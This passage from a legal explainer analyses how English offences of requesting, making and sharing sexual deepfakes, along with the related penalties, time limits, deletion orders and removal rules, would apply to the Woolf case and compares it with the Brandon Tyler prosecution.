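The requesting offence fits Woolf's conduct much better. Under section 66F, which Parliament added in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, prosecutors would have to prove that he intentionally requested a purported intimate image of another person, that she did not consent to the request, and that he did not reasonably believe she did. They would not have to prove a motive. A purported intimate image is one that appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state but is not, or is not only, a real photograph or film.

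Woolf wrote that he "would love to see her faked", which is more a wish than a request, but the section covers requests "however expressed", including those made in general terms. It applies whether the request is sent to a particular person or left where anyone can read it. Consent must also match the audience, so a woman who let a friend approach one editor would not have agreed to a public request.

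The crime is complete even if nobody makes the image, so police would not need to recover a finished deepfake of Jodie or identify the forum user who made it. It also applies wherever the people asked are, which answers the question about foreign makers that Lord Banner put to the minister in 2024. The section has no equivalent rule for a requester who is abroad.

A separate part of section 66F covers anyone who asks for a deepfake to include or leave out something in particular, such as a detail of the woman's appearance. Another user in the thread who made such a suggestion would commit his own offence, even if Woolf had asked first.

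### Offering more photographs in return

Parliament did not create an offence of supplying photographs for a deepfake, so Woolf's offer of more pictures would mainly help to show that his request was serious. Section 66F deals more directly with cases where the maker offers to produce a deepfake on certain conditions. Agreeing to the offer, or meeting the conditions, counts as a request. If a forum user had offered to make a deepfake of Jodie in exchange for clearer photographs, Woolf could be guilty just for sending them.

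He might also be liable for helping the maker, because supplying the pictures assists the creation offence. That argument is fairly simple if the maker is in England but much harder if he is abroad. Prosecutors would have little reason to use it, because the request is already a crime with the same maximum sentence.

Woolf also published Jodie's location and other identifying details. None of the three offences covers that, though it would be relevant to a harassment charge.

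### Making and posting the finished deepfakes

The creation offence, section 66E, applies to someone who intentionally creates a purported intimate image of another person without her consent and without reasonably believing that she consents, even if he never shows it to anyone. The offence would cover forum users in England who made deepfakes of Jodie, but not Woolf unless he edited pictures himself. Retouching a real nude photograph is not creation unless the result shows something intimate, or a person, that was not in the original. Pasting a woman's face onto a pornographic actress's body clearly counts as creation.

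Posting a finished deepfake falls under the sharing offence, which covers fabricated images as well as real ones. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a guide by the law firm Kingsley Napley, confirms that this includes deepfakes. For the basic offence, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intentionally shared the image without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. For one of the two more serious forms, they must also prove that he meant to cause the victim alarm, distress or humiliation, and for the other, that he shared the image for his own or someone else's sexual gratification. A man who uploads a deepfake to a pornographic site would have difficulty denying that he did so for sexual gratification.

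Reports conflict about who uploaded the edited pictures. Who did so would matter today, because Woolf could face the more serious sharing charge if he uploaded them himself. If strangers did, prosecutors could still argue that he encouraged them by asking for deepfakes on a public site, but they would have to show that he wanted or expected the results to appear there.

Forum users who only looked at the deepfakes of Jodie, or saved copies, would probably commit none of these offences. In South Korea, by contrast, possessing, buying, saving or watching sexually explicit deepfakes carries up to three years in prison, and making them up to seven, according to Bailie (2026) in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly. The online safety charity SWGfL notes that Scotland and Northern Ireland have no equivalent yet of the creation and requesting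 offences, though both governments are considering one.

### Excuses, time limits and devices

Someone charged with making or requesting a deepfake has a defence if he can prove that he had a reasonable excuse. The Act gives no examples, but ministers had satire and the testing of AI systems in mind. Nothing in the public record suggests an excuse that would have helped Woolf. The government must publish a review of the defence by February 2028.

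Technology companies may soon have less need for a general defence. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to create a separate defence for people they authorise to test whether technology can produce illegal images. This defence could cover section 127 and the basic sharing offence, as well as the making and requesting offences. If ministers use this power, the main remaining argument for a general defence will be free expression.

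Magistrates can normally try a summary offence only if prosecutors start the case within six months of the crime. For making or requesting deepfakes, prosecutors have up to three years, provided they start within six months of having enough evidence. A slow police investigation need not use up those six months, because they begin only when the prosecutor has that evidence. Section 127 already had a similar rule. A woman who discovers a request four years later will still be too late for a prosecution. The two serious forms of the sharing offence have no time limit. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the three-year rule will also apply to basic sharing.

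Courts could already confiscate property that an offender had used to commit a crime. The 2025 Act makes it easier to take a device that holds the images, because the court must treat a deepfake, and anything containing it, as used to commit the offence. The explanatory note to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* gives phones, laptops and hard drives as examples. If the offender requested a deepfake, the rule covers any deepfake of the woman that he holds because of his request, even if it is not the one he asked for. A court could now take Woolf's devices instead of only telling him to delete the pictures on them.

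### Penalties, anonymity and registration

A man who did only what Woolf certainly did, which was to ask, would face the same maximum prison term as in 2021.

| Offence | Maximum prison term | Automatic anonymity for the victim | Sex-offender registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive message (section 127) | 6 months | No | No |
| Requesting a deepfake (66F) | 6 months | Yes | No |
| Making a deepfake (66E) | 6 months | Yes | No |
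| Sharing, basic form (66B) | 6 months | Yes | No |
| Sharing to cause alarm, distress or humiliation (66B) | 2 years | Yes | No |
| Sharing for sexual gratification (66B) | 2 years | Yes | In some cases |

Six months would also be the limit for all the requests together, as it was in 2021. The 2025 Act would raise the maximum to 51 weeks, but only if ministers bring into force a sentencing provision that Parliament passed in 2003. Woolf might well receive a sentence today for the requests alone that is close to the one he got in 2021.

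The more serious sharing charges can go to the Crown Court, where a judge can impose up to two years in prison on each count and order some terms to run one after another. The total must be proportionate to the offending as a whole, but it can exceed six months.

Jodie would also automatically receive lifelong anonymity, because the new offences are in the part of the Sexual Offences Act that grants it to victims. It would be a crime to publish anything likely to identify her as a victim, so she would not have to rely on journalists agreeing to use a pseudonym. It would also be harder for a police force to tell her that no crime had taken place, or to treat the case as being about rude captions, though officers would not necessarily answer her emails any faster.

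Registration as a sex offender would depend on the charge. An adult convicted of sharing an intimate image for sexual gratification must register with the police if the victim was under 18 or if he receives a prison term, even a suspended one, or a community sentence of at least 12 months. Parliament did not add making or requesting deepfakes to the list of offences that lead to registration, so a man convicted only of requesting one would not have to register.

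### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

This Act became law on 29 April 2026 and covers some of what the earlier offences left out. The ban on nudification tools and the 48-hour removal rule took effect on 29 June. Kingsley Napley gives that date for the Act as a whole, but image deletion orders had still not come into force in August.

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, courts will be able to make a deletion order against anyone convicted of sharing, making or requesting a deepfake, and must give reasons if they do not. The order would require the offender to destroy or delete intimate images and to remove any he had put online, so far as reasonably practicable. Breaking it carries up to five years in prison, ten times the present maximum for requesting a deepfake. The order covers only images that the offender possesses or controls, and courts can make one only for offences committed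 after the power takes effect. Even if a court could make one against Woolf, it would not remove any deepfakes of Jodie that strangers had posted from their own accounts.

The 48-hour rule is more useful for that problem, because the victim does not need a conviction or even a suspect. She, or someone acting for her, reports the image to the website or search engine. The company must have proportionate systems designed to take it down as soon as reasonably practicable and within 48 hours, along with any copies it identifies. It can refuse if it considers the image is not covered. The rule applies to content that amounts to a sharing offence, which includes finished deepfakes. Woolf's clothed photographs and written requests would fall outside it.

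*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (February 2026) sets out a government plan to make the creation and requesting offences priority offences under the Online Safety Act. Platforms would then have to take measures to stop users from encountering such requests.

In September 2026 Ofcom, the regulator, launched an enforcement programme on intimate images and warned companies to expect "robust action". Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* concentrates on hash matching, in which a site compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abusive images. This can stop known deepfakes from spreading, but it does not recognise new ones. Ofcom has opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it has not named, under duties that existed before the 48-hour rule.

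Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is also a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for creating purported intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The offence covers a tool if a reasonable person would consider it to be for that use. A supplier has a defence if he took all reasonable steps to prevent its use on someone without consent. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) has guided police on the offence since October.

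The ban targets suppliers of tools, so it would probably not have covered Woolf. But its wording is broad, and a tool can include "information in electronic form" and a service. An editor who advertises on a forum that he will fake pictures on demand is arguably offering such a service. If so, he would face a maximum sentence six times that for making a deepfake. On a very literal reading, the photographs Woolf supplied were also electronic information that helped others to make deepfakes, but a court is unlikely to treat ordinary photographs as a tool for generating images.

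### Enforcement and the case of Brandon Tyler

It is unclear how often prosecutors have used the creation and requesting offences. Both apply only to acts since February 2026, and magistrates try them, usually without a published judgment. Press reports can also mislead about which offences were used. The sentence reported in Enfield Dispatch's *Enfield man jailed for creating explicit images of women and children* (2026) probably rested at least partly on offences other than the creation offence, although the article at first appears to describe a conviction for making deepfakes. The creation offence covers only images that appear to show adults, and the case was in the Crown Court.

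In 2025 Chelmsford Crown Court jailed Brandon Tyler, a 26-year-old bar worker from Essex, for five years after he admitted 15 counts of sharing intimate images for sexual gratification and 18 of harassment. The BBC's *Man jailed for using AI to create deepfake porn* reports that he copied social media pictures of women he knew, altered them with AI and posted them on a forum that glorified rape. The court heard that he made 173 posts involving 20 women between March 2023 and May 2024.

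Much of this resembled what Woolf had done, but Tyler made the deepfakes himself and undoubtedly posted them. He also published victims' phone numbers, and one woman told the court that anonymous callers were still making sexual comments to her. The judge found that he clearly intended to degrade and humiliate the women.

The law had also changed. None of Tyler's charges carried more than two years, so the judge must have ordered some terms to run consecutively, though the BBC does not give the breakdown. Prosecutors could not bring a sharing charge for posts made before 31 January 2024, which may explain some of the harassment counts. The BBC dates the sharing offence to April 2023, but Parliament had not yet passed it then. The harassment counts also suggest that prosecutors in Woolf's case could have tried that charge, though Tyler pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether posts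 on a forum amounted to harassment.

A five-year sentence was too long for the court to suspend. If Tyler had only asked other people to make and post the deepfakes, the maximum sentence for those requests would be six months, even under the law of late 2026.
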